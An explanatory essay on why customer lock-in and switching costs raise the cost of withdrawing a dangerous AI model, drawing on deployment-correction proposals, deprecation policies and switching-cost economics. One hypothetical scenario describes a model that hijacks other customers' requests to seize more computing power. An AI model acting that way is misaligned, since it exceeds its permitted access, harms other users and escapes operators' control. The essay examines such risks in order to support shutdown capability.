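# How customer lock-in raises the cost of withdrawing a dangerous AI model

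## What it means to withdraw an AI model

Withdrawing an AI model means ending access to it, temporarily or permanently, when customers already use it. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train and sell access to frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Customers use them to write software, analyse documents and run parts of their business. Testing before release does not catch every danger. Users may later find a way round a model's safeguards, or connect it to tools that make it more capable than anyone had measured. The developer or a government may then decide that the model should stop running, even though people rely on it.

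Developers rarely withdraw frontier models. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 for every customer three days after its release, to comply with a US government order (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Most customers who lose a model like this have done nothing wrong. How much they lose depends on how far they have built the model into their work and what they can use instead.

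### How customers reach a model, and who can cut them off

Training leaves a model in the form of a very large set of numbers, its weights or parameters. Whoever holds the weights and has the computers to run them can serve the model to others, and can stop. Most customers never hold the weights. They send requests over a connection and get answers back, and a withdrawal closes that connection.

The simplest way to reach a model is through the developer's own app, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Businesses more often use the application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the developer's servers. The developer controls both and can close one without closing the other. OpenAI removed its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 but kept them available through the API, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A model also reaches people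 who have no dealings with its developer, because other firms build it into their products. GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, was among the products that lost access to Fable 5 in June, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026).

Cloud companies also resell access to models, and a developer may need their cooperation to withdraw one. When Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced the release of Fable 5, it offered the model through two services (AWS, 2026). Amazon Bedrock runs the model on AWS's own infrastructure, while Claude Platform on AWS is operated by Anthropic, with AWS handling the billing. The retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* apply to the platforms that Anthropic operates; Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages on its own cloud have their own schedules. In June, AWS told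 Bedrock customers that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access", in a status notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), and AWS complied.

A developer may be unable to cut off access to a model inside a closed government network. The US Department of Defense runs Claude on such networks. In a lawsuit over the department's treatment of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, told the court that Anthropic has no back door or remote "kill switch" in those systems. WIRED's *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quoted his filing, which also says that Anthropic can update the model only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider, and cannot see what military users type into it. Anthropic had a legal interest in showing that it lacked control, but the government later backed away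 from its claim that the company had such access. The department was also working with its cloud providers to make sure that Anthropic's leadership could not change the systems on its own. If Anthropic discovered a danger in that copy of Claude, it could warn the department and offer a fix, but the department and its cloud provider would decide whether to switch the model off.

Last come open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so that no developer can recall them.

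### From blocking one user to shutting a model down

The idea that customers' dependence would make it harder to withdraw a dangerous model comes from *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It borrows the methods that cybersecurity teams use to respond to break-ins. The paper argues that developers need ways to restrict a model already on the market, because tests before release miss some risks and a model can grow more capable in use as people find better ways to prompt it or connect it to other software. It groups these restrictions into five kinds.

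| Kind of restriction | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| On users | Block particular people or groups, or keep access only for an approved list |
| On frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications |
| On capabilities or features | Filter dangerous outputs, shorten the text a model can take in at once, limit how far it acts on its own |
| On uses | Ban high-stakes applications, limit the model's access to tools, offer only narrower versions |
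| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market, cut the power to its servers, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review |

A developer can combine these measures. Even a narrow one can be expensive. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue when it cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But a narrow restriction leaves other customers' work intact, which is why O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to have a graded set of options. They expected a developer to act sooner if acting did not mean breaking everything built on the model.

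Two of their invented scenarios show how the choice might go. In one, a company raises the cap on hourly prompts per customer. Software agents, programs that let the model carry out long tasks by itself, now work much better, and some people use them to run a political destabilisation campaign and steal trade secrets. The company restores the old cap for everyone except approved customers in safety-critical work, such as emergency services, and in this case limiting frequency is enough.

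The other scenario ends in a full shutdown. A user asks a model to develop an antiviral drug, and the model hijacks other customers' requests to get more computing power. An automatic limit suspends access for all but a short list of essential users. Those users keep getting answers to questions they never asked, so the partial suspension has not contained the problem. The security team's leader then shuts the model down without waiting for the chief executive to wake up. The company does not replace it with an earlier model, because nobody yet knows whether the earlier ones would behave the same way.

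Nuclear reactors and stock exchanges have long had systems that stop operation quickly when something goes wrong. O'Brien and colleagues argued that shutting down a frontier model was likelier to do customers serious harm than a targeted restriction. A shutdown could break customers' applications and drive them to a competitor, and in some industries it could cause deaths or heavy economic damage. They proposed that developers and customers agree beforehand on a fallback model or another substitute, such as ordinary software or human staff. For the most dangerous uses, such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, they thought a fallback might be the wrong answer and that it could be safer to keep AI out from the start.

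In two footnotes, the authors predicted that the problem would worsen as more people used models, and used them for more sensitive work. Customers, shareholders and possibly regulators would then give developers stronger reasons not to withdraw a model. The authors contrasted this with two early shutdowns. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it made things up. Neither had been around long enough for much to depend on it. A model's age has since become a poor guide to how much depends on it. Fable 5 was also withdrawn after three days, and Anthropic described it as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

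All of this was a forecast based on reasoning and hypothetical cases. The paper listed the concrete harm from withdrawing a model among its unanswered questions.

Later work has turned parts of the proposal into requirements. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a safety analysis, includes the rule that a deployment must never create technical or operational dependencies that prevent a safe rollback or emergency shutdown. If it does, the operator must restore the ability to shut the system down before it continues any safety-relevant activity. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls for documented procedures to slow access, suspend a customer, retire a version with notice and, in a catastrophe, terminate the whole platform. It finds that four vendors offer these in part. Such procedures ensure that a developer is able to withdraw a model, but a developer with all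 of them in place could still hesitate to do so because of what its customers would lose.

### What a customer depends on

Dependence is how much a customer loses if it has to do without a model, whether or not it could switch to another. A customer can depend on a supplier, on a particular model, or on a level of capability that any of several models could provide, and withdrawing a model affects each kind of dependence differently.

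An insurer that uses a model to read claims may depend mainly on the model's supplier, because it has signed a contract, passed a security review and trained its staff on that company's tools. If the supplier withdraws one model and keeps the rest running, the insurer can switch to another without leaving the supplier. Customers had this option after AWS's notice in June, because every other Anthropic model, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Losing the supplier altogether would hurt such a customer far more. The Department of Defense faced that loss when it ruled out all of Anthropic's software. Dependence on a supplier can also be weak. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of card payments which found that consumers who pay for AI services often cancel or switch.

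The insurer may instead depend on one particular model. It has worded its instructions to suit that model and checked thousands of the model's answers against those of human staff. It would have to repeat much of that work even if it switched to a newer and better model from the same supplier. Ordinary users can also be attached to a model. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT at once, then restored some of them after users complained, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. Those users wanted the older models back even though they still had the same supplier and a newer model.

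If the insurer's claims are so complicated that only the best models can read them, it depends on a level of capability rather than a particular model, and it loses little by switching to a rival's model that is good enough. But if the danger comes from the capability itself, any substitute good enough for the customer may carry the same risk. A model that can repair difficult software, for example, can probably also find weaknesses for an attacker. When Anthropic objected to the June order, it said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what had alarmed the government. If so, both legitimate customers and people who meant harm could have used those models instead.

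### Withdrawal, rollback, deprecation and pause

AI companies routinely withdraw models for reasons unrelated to danger. Deprecation is the planned retirement of a model after notice to customers, and Anthropic does it to free capacity for newer models. It promises at least 60 days' notice for models it has released publicly. On 30 September 2026, for instance, Anthropic told developers who used Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model would retire on 30 November and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a replacement. Requests to the old model have returned an error since the retirement date.

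OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models, three for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Customers are meant to use the time to compare the old model with its replacement and fix what breaks. OpenAI makes an exception where "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". An earlier version of the policy page, OpenAI's *Deprecations*, also promised as much notice as reasonably possible in such cases, but the current version omits that sentence.

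A retirement schedule gives customers little protection from withdrawal. AWS's Bedrock documentation page *Claude Fable 5* lists the model's end of life as no earlier than 9 June 2027, but customers lost access to it on 12 June 2026. Deprecation is still useful evidence about withdrawal because it shows what changing models costs when everyone has months to prepare. A sudden withdrawal will usually cost more.

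A retired model can also remain available to some users. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its app, and to others on request. A developer that withdrew a model because it was dangerous would have to end this kind of access too.

A rollback replaces a deployed model with an earlier version. Customers keep a working service but lose whatever the newer model did better, so a rollback usually hurts them less than a withdrawal without a replacement. It helps only if the earlier version does not pose the same danger, which the company in the antiviral scenario could not assume. The earlier version must also be ready to run, and each deprecation leaves fewer earlier versions in service.

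A pause stops the training or release of new models while existing ones stay available, so customers miss only the improvements they were expecting. Companies have partly planned for pauses. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that of twelve published company safety policies, nine set conditions for halting deployment plans and eight for halting development. Those conditions mostly concern models that lack adequate safeguards before release, when stopping is easier because no customer has built anything on them. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had suspended internal access to a model built for very long tasks after limited use by its own staff revealed new kinds of failure (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). The suspension did not require any outside customer to find a replacement.

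The developer and its resellers can end most kinds of access to a dangerous model within hours. The difficulty is mainly the loss this would cause and the pressure from everyone who would bear it. O'Brien and colleagues expected both to grow with adoption. They could be wrong if customers can move their work to another model in an afternoon, because then even very wide adoption need not stand in the way of a withdrawal. But a developer whose customers need months to move will face that pressure when it most needs to act quickly.

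## How switching costs lock customers in

Switching costs explain much of why customers stay with one seller when another offers something better or cheaper. A switching cost is the one-time cost of moving from one supplier or model to another. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the field, trace this cost to investments that work only with the current seller and that a customer who leaves must make again. A customer is locked in when its switching cost exceeds what it would gain by moving. If a rival's service would save a company $30,000 but the move would cost $50,000, the company stays, and the rival would have to improve its offer by more than $20,000 to win it over.

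### What makes switching expensive

| Kind of cost | What the customer pays for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Getting to know another product | Moving staff to a different software package |
| Integration | New equipment and working arrangements | Returning rented machines and renting from another supplier |
| Contract | Rewards or rebates that depend on staying | Giving up an airline's frequent-flyer benefits |
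| Search | Finding and comparing other sellers | Working out which bank has the better terms |
| Uncertainty about quality | The risk that the new product is worse | Dropping a brand that works for one never tried |

Search costs and doubts about quality affect a first purchase as well as a later one, so strictly speaking they are related to switching costs rather than a type of them. Farrell and Klemperer treat them separately from switching costs but point out that they have much in common. For instance, search costs also make a firm's current market share matter for its future profits. Switching costs can also be psychological, because people tend to grow fonder of a product once they have chosen it.

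Some switching costs arise only once. A person who has learned two software packages can switch between them freely, while someone who rents equipment incurs a cost with every change of supplier. A company whose staff already know a second supplier's product has therefore done some of the work needed to switch. Contract costs mostly transfer money between the customer and the supplier. When a traveller gives up a free flight, the airline saves what the traveller loses, but retraining staff or rebuilding software takes extra work.

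### Cheap at first, expensive later

Suppose two identical sellers each spend $100 a year to serve a customer. Once the customer has spent a year with one seller, switching to the other would cost it $40. Neither seller can commit in the first year to a second-year price.

In the second year, the rival can charge as little as $100, its cost. Switching would cost the customer another $40, or $140 in all, so the current seller can charge just under $140 and keep the customer. Both sellers know that whoever wins the customer in the first year will make $40 in the second, so they bid the first-year price down to $60.

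In general, if serving the customer costs *c* each year and the switching cost is *s*, the price is *c* − *s* in the first year and *c* + *s* in the second. The customer pays a total of 2*c*, or $200 here, the same as if moving were free. This holds whether or not the customer foresees the increase, because both sellers would raise their prices by the same amount. Klemperer described such price paths in 1987, and Farrell and Klemperer call them "bargains followed by ripoffs".

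In real markets, opening discounts and contracts seldom protect customers fully from the effects of lock-in. A very low opening price can attract people who leave as soon as it ends. Sellers may also spend their expected profits on advertising instead of discounts. A contract that fixes only the price gives locked-in customers little protection, because the seller can still lower quality.

Many relationships also last longer than two years. Farrell and Klemperer describe a version without a final year, in which new sellers can enter at any time. Let φ be the chance that a customer is still in the market a year later, and δ today's value of a dollar due in a year. New customers pay *c* − φδ*s* and established ones pay *c* + (1 − φδ)*s*. If φ and δ are both 0.9, a new customer in the example pays $67.60 and an established one pays $107.60. The gap is still $40, but the established customer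 pays only $7.60 more than it costs to serve, because rival sellers are offering it a price of $67.60.

The seller loses $32.40 in the first year and recovers it at $7.60 a year for as long as the customer stays. If it has to stop serving its customers after a year or two, it never recovers the loss. So a company that has priced low to win customers has its own reason to fear a withdrawal, apart from any harm to those customers.

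### Why sellers hurry

Klemperer (1995), in *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs*, describes current market share as an important determinant of a firm's future profits. Each firm has to choose between a low price that attracts more customers and a high price that earns more from its existing customers. Early in a market's life, firms have few existing customers and many still to attract, so the low price tends to be better.

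In the example, winning the customer is more expensive in the second year than in the first. In the first year, a seller can win the customer by charging slightly less than its competitor. A year later, the current seller would cut its price to $100 rather than lose the customer, so a challenger would have to charge less than $60 and would have no third year in which to recover the loss.

The incentive grows with the switching cost. If moving cost $80 instead of $40, the first-year price would drop to $20 and the second-year price would rise to $180. A seller that expects customers to build its product deep into their work can afford a lower starting price, which brings in more of them sooner. It may also try to raise the switching cost after the sale. Suppose it wins the customer at $60 and then adds features that work only with its own product, which raise the cost of moving to $70. It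 can charge $170 in the second year and keep the extra $30, unless its rivals had the same plan and bid the first-year price down further. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives the example of Gillette, which repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other manufacturers could not sell blades that fit.

Competition can return all of this money to customers through low opening prices, as it does in the simple example, but it doesn't make it easier for them to leave. A customer that pays a fair $200 over two years still faces a $40 switching cost at the end of the first year. When sellers compete harder for new customers, the market fills faster with customers who face this cost.

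### How large switching costs are

Switching costs are hard to measure because nobody can observe them directly. A customer that renews every year may be locked in or may simply like the product. To tell the two apart, economists track the same customers' choices as prices change. If people who bought brand A keep buying it after brand B becomes the better deal, while similar people who have never bought A choose B, the difference suggests a switching cost.

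Farrell and Klemperer review several studies of switching costs. One found that US government agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s tended to choose the vendor they already had, even after the analysis allowed for other reasons why that vendor might suit them. Another put the cost of changing banks in Norway at about 4% of a customer's loan. A third, on breakfast cereal, estimated the cost of changing brands at $3.43, more than the price of any box on the shelf. That estimate must include habit, since picking up a different box takes no effort.

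*Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* provides a more recent estimate. It fits a model of how people choose plans to data on individual customers of California's exchange, the marketplace for private cover set up under the Affordable Care Act, where four insurers dominate. The estimated cost of inertia, meaning whatever keeps people in their existing plan, was 44% of the average premium. In the model, average premiums would fall by 13.2% without inertia, because insurers would lose much of their power over customers who rarely switch.

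These are mostly household purchases, so the figures are weak evidence about a company that has built its own software around a supplier. That company's switching cost could be far higher as a share of what it pays, or close to nothing if its engineers planned from the start to be able to move. The mainframe purchases are the nearest parallel, but they show only that switching costs probably mattered, not how large they were.

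### When switching costs lower prices

*Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2006) challenged economists' long-held belief that switching costs generally make markets less competitive. In its basic model, two firms sell somewhat different products to a customer whose tastes vary from one purchase to the next. Switching firms costs the customer something, but the customer sometimes switches anyway. As the switching cost increased, average prices first fell and then rose. In one set of calculations, the customer stayed loyal 77% of the time and still paid less on average than with no switching cost.

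*Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* used households' purchases of refrigerated orange juice and margarine to estimate switching costs at between 15% and 60% of the purchase price. With those values, a fuller version of the paper's model produced lower prices than it did without switching costs, by as much as 18% in the published version (2009). Prices did not rise even when the switching cost was about as large as the price of the product.

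The economist Luís Cabral explained the result in *Commentaries and Rejoinder* (2009), an exchange published alongside the article. A switching cost gives a firm reason both to charge existing customers more (harvesting) and to charge less to win future ones (investing). When the switching cost is small, the firm that has the customer raises its price a little and its challenger cuts its own by about the same amount, so harvesting hardly affects the average price. But both firms also want the customer's future business, which pushes both prices down. The explanation holds only if the firms are about equally likely to make the sale. If one has a much better product, or if switching costs are large, harvesting can outweigh investing.

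Evidence from telephone services, however, suggests that switching costs can raise prices. American businesses once had to give up their toll-free 800 numbers if they changed phone company. Viard's *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* found that AT&T and MCI cut their prices when a reform let businesses keep their numbers. Prices fell most on larger contracts, as one would expect if the biggest users had been the most locked in. Jiwoong Shin and K. Sudhir, also part of the 2009 exchange, pointed out that the two findings can both be right. Switching costs may have been high enough to raise prices for phone customers but not for juice buyers.

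A large business that has rebuilt its work around one supplier probably has more in common with those phone customers than with someone choosing margarine. But the dispute is about what customers pay, not how hard it is for them to leave. If anything, prices fall in the work of Dubé and colleagues because firms compete to win customers they expect to keep, so a great many people can still come to depend on a cheap product.

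### Why early choices last

Switching costs tie a customer to its own past purchases, while network effects tie it to what other people buy, because a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. The effect is direct in the case of a telephone, since each new user is another person to call. It can also be indirect, as when a popular operating system attracts more software, which makes the system better for everyone who uses it.

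Economists call a market path-dependent when its long-run outcome depends on early events, including accidents. Suppose tool A is worth $10 to a customer plus $1 for each existing user, while tool B is worth $6 plus $3 for each existing user, and both cost the same. The first customer takes A. For the second, A is worth $11 and B is still worth $6, so that customer also takes A, as does everyone after. Once A has ten users, it is worth $20 to the next customer. If those ten had chosen B, B would be worth $36. Yet nobody wants to move to B alone, because without other users it is worth only $6.

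B's maker could have changed this outcome by paying the first customer just over $4 and the second just over $1. The third would then have chosen B without any payment, since it would be worth $12 against $10 for A. Early adopters' influence over what everyone else ends up using, which Farrell and Klemperer call "excess early power," gives sellers another reason to move quickly.

Klemperer cites Brian Arthur's 1989 work for the pattern of early instability followed by lock-in. Arthur's subject was increasing returns, the tendency of a technology to become more attractive as more people adopt it. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David wrote about in 1985. Typists learned the layout that offices used, so offices bought machines with that layout. David contended that a later design, the Dvorak keyboard, was much better, but by then switching would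 have required typists and employers to change together.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in 1990. They challenged the details of the keyboard story and doubted that network effects matter much in general. If they are right, lasting lock-in to an inferior product is much rarer than the QWERTY story suggests. There is good economic reason to expect this, because the maker of a far better new product can profit by paying customers to switch, as B's maker could have done.

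Klemperer replies that the quality of the Dvorak keyboard does not settle the matter. In the 1800s there was clearly a chance that someone would later design a better keyboard, but it is hard to see what could have persuaded the first typists to wait for it. The market was therefore never a good test of whether waiting was worthwhile. He adds that the wider doubt about network effects is probably a minority view.

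This dispute has limited bearing on the withdrawal of a dangerous product, because Liebowitz and Margolis were arguing about whether customers get stuck with something worse than the alternatives. Even if a dangerous AI model is the best on the market and its customers chose it for good reasons, they would still have to rebuild their work around something else if they lost it.

### Customers who have to leave

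In nearly all of this research, customers are free to stay. Farrell and Klemperer note that in most of the leading models nobody switches. The switching cost affects prices because customers could leave, and the seller sets its price just low enough to keep them. A withdrawal forces every customer to leave at once, so they all incur the switching cost.

Suppose the service in the two-year example is worth $500 a year to the customer, and the seller withdraws it at the start of the second year. If the rival is ready to take over at $100, the customer pays that plus $40 to move, which is the same $140 it would have paid by staying. The seller bears the loss, because it gave up $40 in the first year and now cannot recover it.

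The withdrawal costs the customer nothing only if the seller was already charging as much as it could. If the seller was still charging $100, the withdrawal costs the customer $40. If finding and setting up a replacement takes three months, the customer also loses $125 worth of service and saves only $25 in fees, so the delay costs it another $100, far more than the switching cost. In the original model, the service's $500 value has no effect on the price as long as it exceeds $140, because nobody ever goes without the service. After a withdrawal, that value matters a great deal because it accounts for the part of the loss that comes from the customer's dependence on the service.

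The rival's price may also rise, because competition between the two sellers had kept it at $100. If the rival is the only seller left, it could charge up to $460 before the customer would do better to go without the service.

Network effects can keep users on tool A because nobody wants to be the only one to leave. A forced exit can remove that obstacle, since all of A's users have to leave together. They still need to settle on the same replacement, and if they scatter among several, each will have fewer users than A had.

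Economists have mostly studied switching between firms. Farrell and Klemperer mention in a footnote that switching costs can also exist between products of the same firm, as they did among IBM's computers until it introduced the System/360, a family of compatible machines, but they set such cases aside. A customer that loses one AI model and takes another from the same developer is in much the same position as those earlier IBM customers, because it keeps its supplier but still faces switching costs.

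## What ties customers to one AI model

A company that changes AI models keeps its own data and much of its software. How much it has to redo depends on whether it also changes supplier.

| Tie | Another model from the same supplier | A model from another supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tests | Run the tests again and rewrite the prompts that fail | The same |
| Fine-tuned versions | Repeat the training on the new model and test the result | The same, if the new supplier offers fine-tuning |
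| Agent software | Test how the new model uses its tools | Also adapt the connections to those tools and move stored memory |
| Security certification | Approve the model, where the rules require it | Also review the supplier |
| Staff habits | Learn what the new model does well and badly | Also learn new apps and controls |
| Prepaid cloud spending | Usually nothing | Nothing if the same cloud sells the new model; otherwise pay twice until the commitment ends |
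| Personal attachment | Get used to a different manner | Also rebuild chat history and personal settings |

Prompts, tests and fine-tuned versions tie a customer to a particular model, while prepaid spending ties it to a supplier, often a cloud company rather than the model's developer. The other ties bind the customer to both the model and the supplier to some degree.

### Prompts, tests and fine-tuned versions

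A prompt is the written instruction that a customer's software sends to the model with each request. Programmers adjust their prompts until the answers arrive in the form their software expects, so the prompts end up fitted to one model.

Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe in *Prompt Migration* how this worked at their own company, Tursio, whose product turns plain-language questions into database searches. Each question triggers an average of 33 calls to AI models. Tursio built the product on OpenAI's GPT-4-32k in 2023, and its prompts passed every test with that model. The same prompts passed 98% of the tests with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. Even these small drops broke Tursio's automated software checks. The newer models sometimes invented database columns or failed to sort the results, and GPT-4.5-preview sometimes replied in a format Tursio's software could not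 read. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally, so it no longer filled in what the old prompts left out.

After Tursio rewrote its prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. The company also drew up 110 more questions from customers' real searches, because its existing tests could not show whether a new model was ready for other work. Staff had to check those questions by hand. The original comparison favors GPT-4-32k because Tursio had written its prompts for that model, but any customer that has tuned its prompts will face the same bias, so a better model can fail the customer's tests at first.

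Experiments suggest that moving a prompt to another model usually does modest damage, but the damage is hard to predict. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) took prompts tuned to help one model solve chess puzzles and gave them unchanged to other models. Results improved in 31 of 49 pairings, worsened in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt that had helped its own model most made five other models worse. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) ran a similar experiment with eleven models on a test of logical inference and found that borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. A customer with a simple task may therefore lose very little by changing models, but it has to test the new model to find out.

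Fine-tuning means giving a model extra training on a customer's own examples. The customer can keep the examples but has to repeat the training on a replacement model, because fine-tuning changed only the original model's weights. If a developer withdraws a model because it is dangerous, it will probably have to withdraw the fine-tuned versions too, since they can do most of what the original could. Large companies seem to be relying less on fine-tuning and more on better prompts and on sending different tasks to different models, according to *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a survey by the investment firm a16z. Startups still often fine-tune open-weight models.

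### Agent software

An agent needs tools, such as a search engine or a company's booking system, and software that passes the model's requests to them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes two ways agents tie a customer to a supplier. Suppliers format these requests differently, so a customer that switches has to write an adapter. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard, has reduced that work, though sign-in and the choice of models still vary by supplier. Some suppliers also store an agent's memory and a searchable copy of the customer's documents on their own servers, and exporting these costs money. Switching can therefore become more expensive even as the price of using a model falls.

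The entrepreneur Stephen Messer compares this to Oracle's databases. Customers wrote decades of business rules in a language that only Oracle's software could run, so leaving meant rewriting all of them. Messer advises renting the model but owning the software around it (*Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, 2026).

A sudden withdrawal would also interrupt agents and chatbots mid-task. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) measured the effect of one model taking over a conversation that another began. When Gemini-3 took over from GPT-5-mini, the success rate fell by about six percentage points, and when Claude Haiku took over from GPT-5-nano, it fell by seven or eight. Other handovers did no harm or even helped. The paper recommends replaying old conversations through a fallback model before relying on it. Changing models seems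 to have less effect on whether agents follow their rules. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models pressured to break an agent's rules followed them 94% to 97% of the time, and no two differed by more than 3.3 percentage points.

Agents' share of AI use has grown quickly. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) studied OpenRouter, a service that gives software access to more than 400 models through a single connection. In 2024, requests in which the model called an outside tool made up almost none of the tokens, the fragments of text that models process and suppliers bill for. By April 2026, such requests made up about half. The OECD warned in a 2026 policy brief that switching costs could rise as companies build agents more deeply into their systems.

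Most of these agents probably still work under someone's direction. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) used records from Ramp, a business payments company, and found that businesses' AI use drops sharply at weekends, as their card spending does. Employees who direct an agent all day can notice when its replacement makes mistakes, so a hurried change is less risky than it would be for a system that runs unattended.

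### Approvals, contracts and habits

*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) points out that each new supplier brings a security review, another form of billing and another set of administrative controls. A company does most of this work once per supplier, but some customers must also approve each model, as the US Defense Department does with updates to Claude on its closed networks.

Large companies often commit to spending a minimum amount with a cloud provider in return for a discount, and AI models bought through that provider can count towards that minimum. Sierra Ventures' *How Are CXOs Actually Using AI in 2026?* (2026), an investor's survey of more than 100 executives, found that 74% used GitHub Copilot, largely because of agreements they already had with Microsoft and others. In the a16z survey, 65% said they preferred established suppliers' products when these were available, partly because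 buying them was simpler. Such agreements need not hinder a withdrawal, because a customer that has committed money to Amazon's cloud can spend it there on another developer's model.

Customers also stay with a model out of habit. Wang and colleagues report that many of OpenAI's business customers still used older models because those models "work well enough". Individuals build up chat histories and personal settings that do not transfer easily to another supplier, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Others grow fond of a particular model, as the users who protested over GPT-4o did. Yet in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a small survey of mostly tech-savvy people, 82.4% of respondents used at least two chat assistants. The paper takes this as a sign of low switching costs, but someone who uses two assistants every week may still be upset to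 lose one.

### How often customers move

Customers on OpenRouter often change models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the most used model there typically kept its lead for only a few months. None of the ten most used models in December 2025 had existed that February. But many customers who changed models stayed with the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly fell.

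Spending on OpenRouter also suggests that customers find it easier to leave a model than its developer. According to Borri and colleagues, only 35% of the ten models on which customers spent most were still in the top ten twelve weeks later, compared with 80% for developers. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because there are far fewer developers than models.

A minority of customers stay with one model for much longer. *State of AI* (2026), a study by OpenRouter and a16z, followed groups of users who had started with the same model in the same month. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40% of those who took up Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using it in the fifth month. *State of AI* argues that they stayed because they had built their systems around the first model to solve their problem. They may also have stayed because nothing better had appeared.

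OpenRouter's customers don't represent AI customers in general. The service handles about 2% of the world's AI use, and its customers are mainly software developers who chose it because they wanted to be able to switch models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its data, and expects large companies to switch more slowly once they have tested and approved a model within their systems. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* cites figures from the investor Menlo Ventures that are consistent with this. Only 11% of companies' teams had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from a supplier they already used.

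Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's share of companies' spending on models rose from 24% to 40%, by Menlo's count. Because the market is growing fast, suppliers can gain share this quickly without many customers leaving a rival. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts companies' spending on AI at $177 billion for the year, more than four times the previous year's figure. Growth may now be slowing. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by only 1.65% in October. If that continues, suppliers will have to win more of their business from each other, and changes in market share will be better evidence of switching.

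Ramp's data give mixed evidence on how easily businesses leave an AI supplier. According to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, about 4% of businesses cancel each month at both OpenAI and Anthropic, which would come to about 39% in a year if every customer were equally likely to cancel. The same report concludes that Anthropic grew mainly by adding customers who kept paying OpenAI. However, Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) says that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier, and describes switching costs as low. Both findings can be true if many of the customers who switched came from smaller suppliers. Ramp also counts inexpensive subscriptions, which are much easier to cancel than a system built around a model is to replace.

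A large enough price difference can lead a whole company to switch models. The founder of Lindy, a startup with just over two dozen employees, said the company had spent more on Anthropic's models than on salaries (Michigan Public, 2026, *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*). Lindy then moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, an open-weight Chinese model that cost a tenth as much. But in mid-2025, closed models, which only their developers and chosen partners can run, still handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, even though they cost about six times as much as open-weight models that performed about 90% as well, according to figures in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Switching costs could explain this, but so could privacy concerns or differences in quality that the usual tests miss. By April 2026, open-weight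 models handled 48% of the tokens, so whatever had held customers back was weakening, at least on OpenRouter.

### What the 81% figure measures

The most widely quoted evidence against lock-in is that 81% of companies use three or more model families, up from 68%. A chart in Messer's article, for instance, presents this as the share of companies "running" that many. The figure comes from the a16z survey, which Wang and colleagues published in January 2026. They surveyed 100 senior executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, all on the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. An outside firm chose the executives from its own database rather than at random, and a16z warns that the sample may favour companies that are further ahead with AI. a16z also discloses that it has invested in OpenAI.

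The 81% counts companies that have a model family "in testing or production", and including tests makes a large difference. In the same survey, 44% of companies used Anthropic's models in production, but more than 63% used them in testing or production. The rise from 68% is also uncertain. If both rounds had been random samples of 100 companies, the 13-point increase would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

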